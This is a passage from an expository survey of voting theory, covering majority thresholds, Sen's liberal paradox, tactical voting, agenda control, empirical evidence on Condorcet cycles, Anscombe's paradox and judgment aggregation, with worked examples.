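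Pongou and Tondji prove that when voters look ahead in this way and are never indifferent between two options, a simple majority is enough to guarantee a stable outcome, however many options there are. If voters may be indifferent, the threshold has to rise with the number of options, though more slowly than in a single vote. Pongou and Tondji describe Brexit as a decision with four dimensions: immigration, national security, trade and living standards. Under Greenberg's bound, such a decision would need an 80% majority, but a simple majority would be enough if amendments were allowed and no voter was indifferent between options. The argument relies on voters having a lot of foresight, and a referendum gives them no chance to amend the question.

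### Repeated ballots and the two-thirds rule

A group that has to elect somebody cannot fall back on the status quo. Ponsatí and Zápal, in a model they completed in December 2025, consider voters who hold ballot after ballot until one candidate reaches the threshold, as cardinals do in a conclave. They define two properties:

- A candidate is **electable** if enough voters to reach the threshold would rather elect him than remain deadlocked for ever.
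- A candidate is **stable** if no rival has enough supporters to reach the threshold against him.

A winner is unstable if enough voters prefer a rival, and he may then spend his time in office defending his position. Requiring a larger majority makes it harder to gather a coalition against him, but also harder to elect anyone.

Their first example uses three voters with the same rankings as in Condorcet's cycle. Each voter would accept a first or second choice but would prefer deadlock to a third.

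| Votes needed | Electable candidates | Stable candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B and C | None |
| 3 | None | A, B and C |

With a threshold of two votes, any candidate can win because two voters find him acceptable. But the rankings form a cycle, so whoever wins has a rival with enough support to replace him. With a threshold of three, no rival can gather enough votes to replace a winner, but every candidate has one voter who refuses to support him, so none can win.

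If a fourth voter joins who ranks the candidates A, B, C and also rejects only C, and the threshold is three, then A is acceptable to three voters. Only two voters prefer C to A, so A is both electable and stable.

The same reasoning gives a general answer for three candidates when each of *n* voters rejects exactly one of them. The bound on cycles means that a stable candidate is certain to exist only if the threshold *Q* is more than 2*n*/3. To make a candidate unelectable, at least *n* − *Q* + 1 voters must reject him, so blocking all three takes 3(*n* − *Q* + 1) rejections. There are only *n* rejections to go round, so somebody is sure to be electable if *Q* is less than 2*n*/3 + 1. Together, these conditions require

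2*n*/3 < *Q* < 2*n*/3 + 1.

For the 133 cardinals of 2025, *Q* has to lie between 88.67 and 89.67. The only whole number in that range is 89, which was the actual threshold. No whole number fits if the number of voters is divisible by three, which is why no threshold worked for the group of three. With 120 cardinals, a threshold of 80 would guarantee an electable candidate and 81 a stable one, but neither would guarantee both.

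There may be a stable candidate and an electable candidate but no candidate who is both. In a second example, with five voters and a threshold of four, the only stable candidate is unacceptable to two voters and so cannot get the four votes needed. This cannot happen under the two-thirds result, where each voter rejects only one candidate.

The best threshold depends on the number of candidates and how many of them each voter would accept. If there were four candidates and each voter rejected one, the same calculation would give three quarters, or 100 of 133 cardinals, rather than two thirds. If there were three candidates and each voter accepted only a favourite, no threshold could guarantee both properties. Ponsatí and Zápal argue that recent conclaves have been close to their three-candidate case. According to published accounts, exactly three men received more than 20 votes on the first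 ballot in 2013, and the same happened in 2025. It is much harder to know how many of the three each cardinal would have accepted. At the conclave of 1549, some cardinals said they would rather die there than vote for the other side's candidate.

First ballots can also be misleading. At the Republican convention of 1880, which required only a simple majority to nominate a presidential candidate, James Garfield never had more than two votes in the first 33 ballots but won on the 36th. The Democrats required two thirds in 1924 and took 103 ballots to agree on a compromise candidate, John W. Davis.

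### Which thresholds a group would keep

Barbera and Jackson consider a group that uses the same threshold to decide ordinary proposals and to change the threshold itself. They call a threshold of *s* votes self-stable if no alternative threshold has the support of *s* or more members. In their model, the members don't yet know what proposals will come up, but they know how likely each of them is to support change, and they all care equally about getting their way.

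If all the members are equally likely to support change and their number is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable threshold. This is true even if each member has a 99% chance of opposing any change. When the group divides, each member is as likely as any other to be among the few reformers, so each will probably be on the larger side and therefore wants the larger side to win.

People who differ in their attitude to change want different thresholds. Suppose a group has four conservatives, who each support a typical proposal with probability 0.01, and six reformers, who each support it with probability 0.99. If only four members favour a proposal, they are probably all reformers, so each reformer has about a two-thirds chance of being one of them. With only three supporters, that chance is slightly below one half. The reformers therefore want a threshold of four votes, and by similar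 reasoning the conservatives want eight.

| Current threshold | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 | The four conservatives can vote to raise it |
| 5 or 6 | The six reformers can vote to lower it to 4 |
| 7 or 8 | Neither side has enough votes to change it |

Only seven and eight are self-stable. A simple majority of six would not survive, although it would satisfy the most members on average.

Some groups have no self-stable threshold. Suppose that in a committee of five, three members support change with probability 1/2, a fourth with probability 3/8 and a fifth with probability 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of two, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. If the threshold is four, the first four members lower it to three. The first three then lower it to two, which gives the last two enough votes to raise it to three again.

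This committee's problem arises because it allows a threshold below one half. If the lowest threshold permitted is three votes, the committee will keep it. Barbera and Jackson prove that every group has a self-stable threshold if it rules out thresholds below a simple majority.

A constitution can also set a separate threshold for changing the rules. Simple majority rule for ordinary business will always survive if changing it takes a unanimous vote, because at least one member will object to any higher threshold and at least one to any lower one. Requiring two thirds to change the rule is not always enough. In a group of five conservatives and eleven reformers, with the same probabilities as before, all eleven reformers, more than two thirds of the members, want a threshold below one half. A unanimity requirement can also preserve a threshold that most members dislike, and Barbera and Jackson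 do not claim that the rules most likely to last are the best ones.

A high threshold is least secure when a simple majority can repeal it. California required two thirds of the voters to approve a local school bond, but only a simple majority to pass a statewide proposition changing that requirement. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55%. It passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have been enough to approve a school bond even under the new rule.

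## Rights, tactical voting and agenda control since 1970

The formulas for choosing a threshold mostly assume that people vote honestly on proposals somebody else has picked. In the 1970s, theorists examined what happens when people vote tactically, or when one person controls which proposals come up. They also asked whether a society can combine collective decisions with private rights. The American political scientist William Riker used results like these to argue that the will of the people is an illusion.

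### Sen's liberal paradox

Majority rule is often called illiberal because your neighbours could outvote you on the colour of your own walls. Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that the problem is not limited to majority rule, since giving people even a little private control can conflict with a preference that everybody shares.

In Sen's example, which Econlib retells, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a sexually explicit novel. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather Prude had to read it.

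| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. Whether Prude or nobody reads the book is Prude's own business, and he prefers nobody.
2. Whether Lewd or nobody reads it is Lewd's own business, and he prefers to read it.
3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd.

Society should therefore prefer nobody reading the book to Prude reading it, Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, and Lewd reading it to nobody reading it, which is a cycle. Sen proved that no method can avoid such cycles if it accepts every combination of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and gives at least two people each the final say over one pair of options. A higher voting threshold doesn't help, because the conflict arises even if the threshold is unanimity.

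One way out is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. That removes the third step, so Lewd reads the book. Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should instead be able to waive their rights. Prude can see that if he insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. He therefore waives his right and reads it himself.

Other theorists treat a right as control over one's own actions instead of control over society's ranking. Each man then decides for himself whether to read, so Lewd reads and Prude does not, although both would prefer the reverse. They could sign a contract to swap, but somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading, which would be illiberal. Sen also replied that a society still has to decide which actions each person may control. None of these proposals lets a society both protect private choices and guarantee,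 without further agreement, the outcome everyone prefers.

### Tactical voting

Voters can manipulate Borda's points method, and Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately, in 1973 and 1975, that the same is true of almost every other method. Their theorem covers any method that picks one winner from three or more options, accepts every possible ranking, and lets each option win under some set of ballots. Unless one voter is a dictator, a voter can in some situations get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

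Suppose three committee members have the rankings in Condorcet's cycle: the first ranks the options A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. They hand in their ballots, and a clerk compares A with B, then the winner with C.

| First member's ballot | A against B | Winner against C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | A wins 2–1 | C wins 2–1 | C |
| B, A, C (tactical) | B wins 2–1 | B wins 2–1 | B |

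By pretending to like B best, the first member gets their second choice instead of their last. The false ballot also hides the cycle, because anyone who read the three ballots afterwards would think B was a Condorcet winner.

The theorem does not show that such opportunities are common or easy to spot. The first member needed to know how the others would vote. If preferences are single-peaked and the group always adopts the median voter's favourite, nobody gains by lying.

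Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, study groups whose members know one another's preferences but not how outsiders will vote. A manipulation is "obvious" if it rules out an outcome that every member thinks worse than anything the false ballots could produce, or makes possible one that every member thinks better than anything honest ballots could produce. With at least three voters and three options, every method that always elects a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first allows obvious manipulation by some group, except possibly when there are exactly four voters and three options. But the group must contain at least half the voters, which means at least 51 people in an electorate of 101. Those 51 can guarantee a compromise candidate's victory by all ranking that candidate first.

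### Leading a majority astray

In the committee's honest vote, C won because it entered last, so a chair who preferred A or B could have changed the order. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that such power can be almost unlimited when options differ in two or more ways, as budgets do. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain that a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other unless some option is unbeaten, which is very unlikely.

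For example, the councillors Ann, Ben and Cara each prefer whichever budget is closer to their favourite. In millions of pounds for parks and policing, their favourites are (2, 2), (8, 2) and (5, 8), and the current budget is (5, 4). The chair puts three new budgets to the vote, one after another, and each councillor votes honestly. The table shows how far each budget is from each councillor's favourite.

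| Budget | Ann | Ben | Cara | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4), current | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | |
| (5, 1) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.0 | Ann and Ben |
| (1, 4) | 2.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 | Ann and Cara |
| (10, 8) | 10.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 | Ben and Cara |

Every change wins by two votes to one, but all three councillors like the final budget less than the one they started with. Spending has doubled from £9 million to £18 million. Each councillor gained a little in two of the votes and lost much more in the other.

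Whenever every budget can be beaten, each one loses to some other budget farther from the centre of opinion, so the chair could move the outcome farther out with each vote. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to voters who do not simply prefer the closest option, and confirmed that an agenda can end at an option everybody would like to replace.

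Real chairs have less power than this. They seldom know everyone's preferences, and voters may not bother to support a change they barely prefer. The order of voting can also limit them. Feld and colleagues note that British and American parliamentary procedure normally leaves the status quo until last. If the council did the same, (10, 8) would be put against (5, 4) in the final vote and would lose unanimously.

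Councillors can also protect themselves by looking ahead. If the chair announces all three proposals in advance, Ann can see that (10, 8) would beat (1, 4) in the last vote but lose to (5, 1). She should therefore vote to keep (5, 1), even though she likes (1, 4) best of the four budgets. The council then ends at (5, 1), which a majority prefers to the current budget.

Moving far from the centre can also take many successive votes. Feld and colleagues measure this with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters on either side. For the three councillors, it is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by their favourites. If the yolk is small, an agenda that leads to an extreme result has to be impractically long or swing wildly from one side to the other. McKelvey's theorem therefore shows what a chair could do in ideal conditions,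 but it is weaker evidence of what chairs usually achieve.

### Riker against the popular will

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker combined these results with Arrow's theorem. The same preferences can produce different winners under different voting methods, tactical voters conceal what they want, and whoever controls the agenda may determine the result. Riker concluded that nobody can be sure an outcome reflects what most people want, even when it does. He rejected "populism", his term for the view that laws are right because they carry out the people's will, and defended a more modest "liberalism", in which elections matter because they let voters remove officials.

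According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen responded to Arrow by arguing that a society should look beyond people's rankings and consider how well off they are.

Riker supported his argument with cases from American history. In 1956 the House of Representatives debated a bill to give states federal money to build schools. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Black congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to places that kept their schools segregated. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker thought the original bill would have passed. His explanation, in simplified form, divides the House into three blocs, none of them a majority.

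| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Aid with the amendment | Aid without it | No aid |
| Southern Democrats | Aid without the amendment | No aid | Aid with it |
| Republican opponents of aid | No aid | Aid with the amendment | Aid without it |

These rankings form a cycle. Alternatively, the Republicans may have preferred aid without the amendment to aid with it, and voted for the amendment only to defeat the bill. In that case, aid without the amendment was the Condorcet winner, and tactical voting defeated it. The recorded votes would be the same in both cases, which shows why Riker thought voting results so hard to interpret.

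Gerry Mackie denied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that there had been a cycle. Both explanations depend on a majority for aid without the amendment, but the House never voted between that version and no aid, so Riker had to infer the result. If enough southern Democrats preferred no federal aid, the status quo would have beaten both versions of the bill, making the actual outcome the Condorcet winner. Mackie also objected that Riker's account makes the northern Democrats irrational, since they voted for an amendment that would defeat a bill they wanted.

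Mackie reviewed many other reported cycles, including Riker's remaining cases, and argued that almost all of them rested on mistaken or doubtful evidence. In his view, real preferences are usually orderly enough for reasonable voting methods to agree, and opponents can often undo manipulation. Critics have also argued that Riker's claim undermines his own liberalism, because if election results are arbitrary, voters who remove an official may be punishing the wrong person.

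Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case, and finds no solid evidence that public deliberation has the helpful effect claimed for it. But he also disagrees with Riker about what the paradoxes imply. He argues that they are more troubling for a system in which citizens play only a limited role, such as Riker's, than for one in which they decide policy themselves, as Rousseau wanted.

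### How often cycles occur

The largest recent study of national elections supports Mackie. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys of 424,413 people who rated the parties or candidates in 253 elections in 59 countries. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of parties or candidates. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when they corrected for groups under-represented in the survey. They also checked all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates within the elections and found only five cycles.

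Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted actual ranked ballots instead.

| Votes | Number | No Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National elections, from surveys | 253 | 1 before weighting, 0 after | 0.4% or 0% |
| US ranked-ballot elections | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 | 0% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 | 26.4% |

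Some of these cases may be ties rather than cycles. Todd and Volić mark two of the Scottish elections as ties, and exact ties are much more likely in the online polls, which often have only a few dozen voters. In one of the two American cases, a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, voters could not rank all five candidates. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) suggests that the cycle might have vanished if they had been able to.

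Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles to ideology. In their survey of the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the Green Left by 376 to 368. Reversing both narrow results would have produced a cycle. But only voters who ranked the Green Left first, the VVD second and D66 last could help to reverse both. Few people prefer both ends of the political spectrum to the middle, and only 50 of the 938 respondents had this ranking.

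Cycles may be more common where options are harder to arrange along a single dimension. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined many kinds of ranking data, including sports results, and found a Condorcet winner in 86% of cases but in only 37% of rankings of cities. National surveys also miss some plausible cycles. Earlier researchers suspected a cycle in the 2016 US presidential election, but Barbaro and Kurella could not test for it because their data covered only two candidates.

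The evidence is strong for elections between a few parties or candidates, but much weaker for legislatures, where members can draft new options and combine unrelated questions. Riker's worry about agendas is therefore harder to dismiss than his worry about elections. Even in elections, a Condorcet winner, which would beat each rival head to head, may still lose. Barbaro and Kurella found that under proportional representation the Condorcet winner was the largest party only 61% of the time. In Mexico's presidential election of 2000, Vicente Fox won the most votes although, in their data, he would have lost to each main rival head to head.

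### Split Cycle and Stable Voting

Oakland, California, had a real cycle in its November 2022 school board election. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The city used instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. Officials first declared Resnick the winner, then found an error in the count and declared Hutchinson the winner.

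Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit have proposed two rules that settle cycles by the size of each win. Split Cycle, which they describe in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020), finds the narrowest win in each cycle and then discards all of these wins. In Oakland, it discards Manigo's 46-vote win over Hutchinson. Nobody else beat Hutchinson, so he is elected.

Split Cycle can leave more than one candidate undefeated. Holliday and Pacuit's *Stable Voting* (2021) offers a way to choose among them. Its underlying idea is that if A beats B and would win without B, then B's entry should not normally make A lose. The rule lists every pair of candidates A and B by A's margin over B, from largest to smallest, counting losses as negative margins. It elects A from the first pair in which A would win if B dropped out.

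| Pair | Margin | Who drops out | Would the first candidate win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resnick and Manigo | +557 | Manigo | No, Hutchinson beats Resnick |
| Hutchinson and Resnick | +299 | Resnick | No, Manigo beats Hutchinson |
| Manigo and Hutchinson | +46 | Hutchinson | No, Resnick beats Manigo |
| Hutchinson and Manigo | −46 | Manigo | Yes, Hutchinson beats Resnick |

Hutchinson wins again. In any three-candidate cycle with unequal margins, both rules elect the candidate with the narrowest loss. With more candidates, Stable Voting works out who would win each smaller election, and it considers only candidates who are undefeated under Split Cycle. A simpler version drops that restriction. In *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025) proved that when no two margins are equal, the simpler version still elects an undefeated candidate in elections with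 up to six candidates, but may not with seven.

All these smaller elections take time to compute. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou, 2026) proved that finding the winner belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general method. Existing programs can handle only about 25 to 30 candidates, which is enough for most public elections, and Holliday and Pacuit point out that a Condorcet winner usually makes the calculation unnecessary. Explaining the results to voters may be harder. In a 15-candidate example from Dickey and colleagues, the simpler version elects a candidate who beats only one opponent, even though another candidate beats ten.

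## Majority votes on several linked questions, 1976 to 2025

A majority cycle needs at least three options, but one can arise even when a group votes only on yes-or-no questions. The answers to several questions together make up a package, and three questions allow eight packages. Majorities can approve every item in a package that most voters would reject as a whole. They can also accept all the reasons for a verdict and still vote against it.

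### Anscombe's paradox

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described the problem with packages in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). Suppose five councillors vote on whether to build a library, a swimming pool and a market hall. One wants only the library, one only the pool and one only the market hall, while the other two want all three.

| Councillor | Library | Pool | Market hall | Votes lost |
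|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | |

Each building wins its vote, but councillors 1, 2 and 3, who are a majority of the council, each lose two of the three votes. If they care equally about the three questions, they would rather build nothing than build everything. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* that an opponent could then call a final vote between these two packages and win it.

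Simple majority still puts as many individual votes as possible on the winning side, as in Rae's calculations. Here nine of the 15 votes win, but the six losing votes all belong to three people.

The packages also form a majority cycle if each councillor prefers whichever package matches more of her answers. Building only the library beats building nothing by three to two, because councillors 1, 4 and 5 want a library. The library and pool together beat the library alone, all three buildings beat the library and pool, and building nothing beats all three buildings. Baharav and colleagues prove that when voters agree on how important each issue is, only a package that follows the majority on every issue can be a Condorcet winner. Any other package would lose to a version that switched one decision to the majority's side.

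If five people answered three questions by tossing coins, Anscombe's paradox would occur about 1.5% of the time. Real opinions tend to be correlated, which can make the paradox more or less likely.

### Voting by party or by issue

In 1902 the Russian political writer Moisei Ostrogorski criticised party government and argued for more direct forms of democracy. Rae and Daudt later gave his name to a paradox in which a vote between parties gives a different result from votes on the issues. Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2018) illustrates it with three voters and two parties, the Mountain Party and the Plain Party. Each voter supports the party she agrees with on most issues.

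| Voter | Economic policy | Social policy | Foreign policy | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mountain | Plain | Plain | Plain |
| 2 | Plain | Plain | Mountain | Plain |
| 3 | Mountain | Plain | Mountain | Mountain |
| Majority | Mountain | Plain | Mountain | Plain |

The Plain Party wins the election, although most voters agree with the Mountain Party on economic and foreign policy.

If the five councillors chose between a party that promised all three buildings and one that promised none, the party that promised none would win by three votes to two, although a majority wanted each building. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) describes this as a limit on populism, since a party can take the majority's side on every issue and still lose.

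The paradox does not show that voting on separate issues is better than voting on parties, though Ostrogorski would have preferred it. Building everything matches nine of the 15 opinions, compared with six for building nothing. But building nothing pleases three people on most issues, while building everything pleases only two. Someone who wants to match the most opinions should therefore vote issue by issue, while someone who wants most people to be satisfied overall has a reason to prefer the vote on parties.

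### The rule of three-fourths

Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side has at least 75% of the votes on average across the issues. The proof counts the winning votes in two ways.

1. Count them issue by issue. The winning share of all the votes cast is the average size of the majority, which was 60% for the five councillors.
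2. Count the same votes person by person. If the paradox occurs, a share *d* of the voters, where *d* is more than one half, lose on most issues. Less than half of their votes are on the winning side. The remaining voters, a share of 1 − *d*, can at best win every time.
3. The winning share of all votes is therefore less than (*d* × ½) + (1 − *d*), which equals 1 − *d*/2.
4. Since *d* is more than one half, 1 − *d*/2 is less than three quarters.

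The average majority is therefore below 75% whenever the paradox occurs. This limit can't be lowered much. Suppose 101 people vote on 101 issues, and 51 of them win on 50 issues each while the other 50 win on all 101. The paradox occurs because most voters lose on most issues, yet the average majority is about 74.5%.

The average can include close votes, so the rule still applies if one issue passes with 55% and another with 95%. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) suggests that the rule is one reason some constitutional amendments need a three-quarters majority. But the best-known example, the requirement that three quarters of the states ratify an amendment to the US Constitution, is nearly two centuries older than Wagner's proof.

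Wagner's rule also does not protect a persistent minority. If the same 25% of voters lose every vote, the average majority is 75%, which satisfies the rule. Wagner generalized the rule in *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984). If more than a share α of the voters lose on more than a share β of the issues, the average majority is less than 1 − αβ. To guarantee that no more than a fifth of voters lose on most issues, the average majority would have to be at least 1 − (0.2 × 0.5), or 90%.

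Other conditions concern how similar the voters are. According to Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, Laffond and Lainé showed that the paradox cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues. Councillors 1 and 2 disagree on two of the three issues, so the council does not meet this condition.

The paradox is also impossible if voters agree on how important each issue is and the issues can be ordered in a line so that each voter says yes to everything from one end up to some point. Some issues may first be reworded as their opposites. This ordering condition resembles Black's condition for avoiding cycles. Baharav and colleagues found a quick way to test whether such an ordering exists, but also showed that with many voters and issues, random opinions almost never allow one.

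### Finding a package that most voters will accept

Voters rarely consider every issue equally important. Baharav and colleagues let each voter divide a weight of 1 among the issues, and each issue goes to the side with the greater total weight. A voter supports a package if it matches her opinion on issues that carry more than half of her weight. Wagner's proof still works with weight in place of votes, so Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if at least 75% of all the weight is on the winning sides. If everyone uses the same weights and every issue has a majority of at least 75%, no other package can beat the package of winning positions in a head-to-head vote.

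Below that level, weights can create new conflicts. Suppose nine residents are considering a pool and a library, and all of them want the library. Four want the pool and give the issue a weight of 0.9, while five oppose it and give the issue 0.6. The pool wins 3.6 to 3.0 because its supporters care more. But all nine judge a package mainly by whether it includes the pool, so any package with the pool loses five votes to four against any package without it. Deciding each issue by strength of feeling can therefore produce a package that most people would vote down.

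Some acceptable package always exists, because the voters who reject one package would accept its opposite. But the opposite may go against the majority on every issue, as building nothing would. Fritsch and Wattenhofer proved that when a group gives all *t* issues equal weight, at least half the voters will support some package that follows the majority on at least (*t* + 1)/2 of them, rounded up.

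For three issues, that means two. If the council drops the market hall, councillors 1, 2, 4 and 5 each agree with two of the three decisions, so the package of library and pool passes by four votes to one. But three councillors want the market hall, so the compromise holds only if nobody proposes adding it back.

Sometimes no package can do better than this guarantee. Suppose seven voters each want a different one of seven projects, and six others want all seven. Ten of the 13 voters would support a package of four projects. Any package of five or more would lose by seven votes to six, even though a majority wants each project.

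Constantinescu and Wattenhofer gave an efficient method for finding a package that meets the guarantee. They also proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether a package can follow the majority on even one more issue, so computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case. Baharav and colleagues proved that when voters share the same issue weights, there is always an acceptable package that follows the majority on issues carrying more than half the weight. This guarantee does not hold when voters' weights differ. In the example of the nine residents, every acceptable package leaves out the pool, which carries 73% of the total weight.

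It is also hard to check whether any other package would beat the majority's. Baharav and colleagues find some comfort in this, because an opponent would struggle to find a winning package. But ten yes-or-no questions allow only 1,024 packages, which a laptop could compare quickly, so the difficulty protects only groups that vote on many questions.

### Three judges and a contract

Anscombe's councillors could combine their answers in any way, but often the answer to one question limits the answers to others. Suppose a town can afford only two of the three buildings, and three councillors each vote for a different pair. Every building wins by two votes to one, so the council approves all three, although nobody voted for more than two. Grandi uses a similar example to connect votes on packages with the more general problem of combining linked judgments.

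In 1986, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described how this problem arises in courts, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French mathematician Poisson had noticed something similar in 1837. Suppose three judges must decide whether a supplier has broken a contract. She is legally liable if and only if a contract forbade her to sell to a certain firm and she sold to it anyway.

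| Judge | A contract forbade the sale | She made the sale | She is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Every judge has applied the law correctly, but the court as a whole holds that a contract forbade the sale, that the supplier made it, and that she is not liable. Condorcet's cycle has the same pattern if the three columns stand for "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C".

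### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that any method the court could use to combine its judges' opinions violates at least one of four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | One way to give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works whatever consistent opinions the judges hold | Use majority voting only where opinions follow a suitable pattern |
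| Collective rationality | The group reaches a view on every question, and its views are consistent | Leave some questions undecided |
| Anonymity | If judges exchange opinions with one another, the result stays the same | Let the senior judge decide |
| Systematicity | The group's view on a question depends only on the judges' views on that question, and in the same way for every question | Vote on the reasons and deduce the verdict |

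The theorem applies whenever a group has to judge two independent statements and a third that combines them, such as "both are true". The contract case gives a short proof for three judges. Exactly two judges accept each of these statements: a contract forbade the sale, the supplier made the sale, and she is not liable. Because each statement has two supporters, anonymity and systematicity require the method to treat all three alike. If the court accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept their opposites to have a view on every question, and so it contradicts itself again by holding the supplier liable although no contract forbade the sale and she did not make it.

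A later, more general theorem on judgments includes Arrow's theorem as a special case. As with Arrow's conditions, the conflict can disappear if opinions are orderly enough. If an odd number of judges can stand in a line so that, on each question, those who say yes are all at one end, the majority agrees with the middle judge on every question. The majority's views are then consistent because that judge's views are.

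### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

A court can vote on the reasons and deduce the verdict, or it can vote only on the verdict. Voting on the reasons gives the court a coherent explanation that later courts can follow, but in the contract case it makes the supplier liable although two of the three judges think she owes nothing. Voting only on the verdict clears her but leaves the court without an agreed explanation.

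When liability requires both conditions, voting on each condition rather than on liability itself can never help the supplier. Any judge who finds her liable must accept both conditions, so a majority for liability is also a majority for each condition. The table gives the chance that the court finds her liable if each of the three judges is right about each condition 70% of the time, independently of the other judges and of the other condition.

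| The facts | Vote on the reasons | Vote on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A contract forbade the sale, and she made it | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one of these is true | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Neither is true | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Voting on the reasons holds more suppliers liable who broke their contracts, but it also makes more innocent ones pay. With a larger court, voting on the reasons becomes clearly better. When the supplier is liable, each judge gets both reasons right only 49% of the time. By the jury theorem, a very large court will almost certainly find her not liable if it votes on the verdict, and almost certainly find her liable if it votes on the reasons.

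Judges can also manipulate a vote on the reasons. Judge 2 thinks there was no contract and the supplier should win. If he falsely says that she did not make the sale, that reason fails by two votes to one and the court finds for her. He would gain nothing by lying in a vote on the verdict.

A group that decides questions one at a time, and lets earlier answers settle later ones, avoids contradictions but gives power to whoever chooses the order. In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) describe a three-member government deciding whether to take action against a country. The members disagree about whether the country has weapons of mass destruction and about the principle that action is right if and only if it does.

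| Member | It has the weapons | The principle is right | Take action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

If the government votes first on the weapons and the principle, it concludes that it should not act. If it votes first on action and the principle, it decides to act and has to infer that the weapons exist, although two of its three members believe they do not.

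### Thresholds that prevent contradictions

Dietrich and List also worked out how high a voting threshold must be to stop a group from accepting contradictory statements. The threshold depends on what they call minimal inconsistent sets. The statements in such a set cannot all be true, but if we remove any one of them, the rest can be. In the contract case, the largest such set has three members: a contract forbade the sale, the supplier made the sale, and she is not liable.

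Suppose the largest set has *k* members, and the group of *n* people requires *Q* votes to accept any statement. A contradiction is then impossible if

*Q* > *n*(*k* − 1)/*k*.

This bound also rules out cycles among *k* options. It works in both cases because nobody with consistent opinions can accept all *k* statements. Dietrich and List prove that no lower uniform threshold is safe. With three judges and *k* = 3, *Q* must be more than two, so the court has to be unanimous. A court of nine needs seven votes. If liability depended on four conditions instead of two, *k* would be 5 and the court of nine would need eight votes. With eight conditions, it would have to be unanimous.

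A high threshold may leave the court without a view. Suppose nine judges divide into three groups of three, which share the opinions of judges 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Six judges accept that a contract forbade the sale, six accept that the supplier made the sale, and six think she is not liable. None of these majorities reaches the required seven votes, so the court decides none of the three questions.

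A group that decides by supermajority can also accept the reasons for a conclusion without accepting the conclusion. If seven of nine judges accept that a contract forbade a sale and seven accept that the defendant made the sale, as few as five may accept both. The court then accepts both reasons but has no view on liability, because a five-to-four vote falls short of the required supermajority. Dietrich and List show that when the statements being voted on include three or more that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were dropped, only a unanimity rule guarantees that a group will accept everything that follows from the statements it has accepted.

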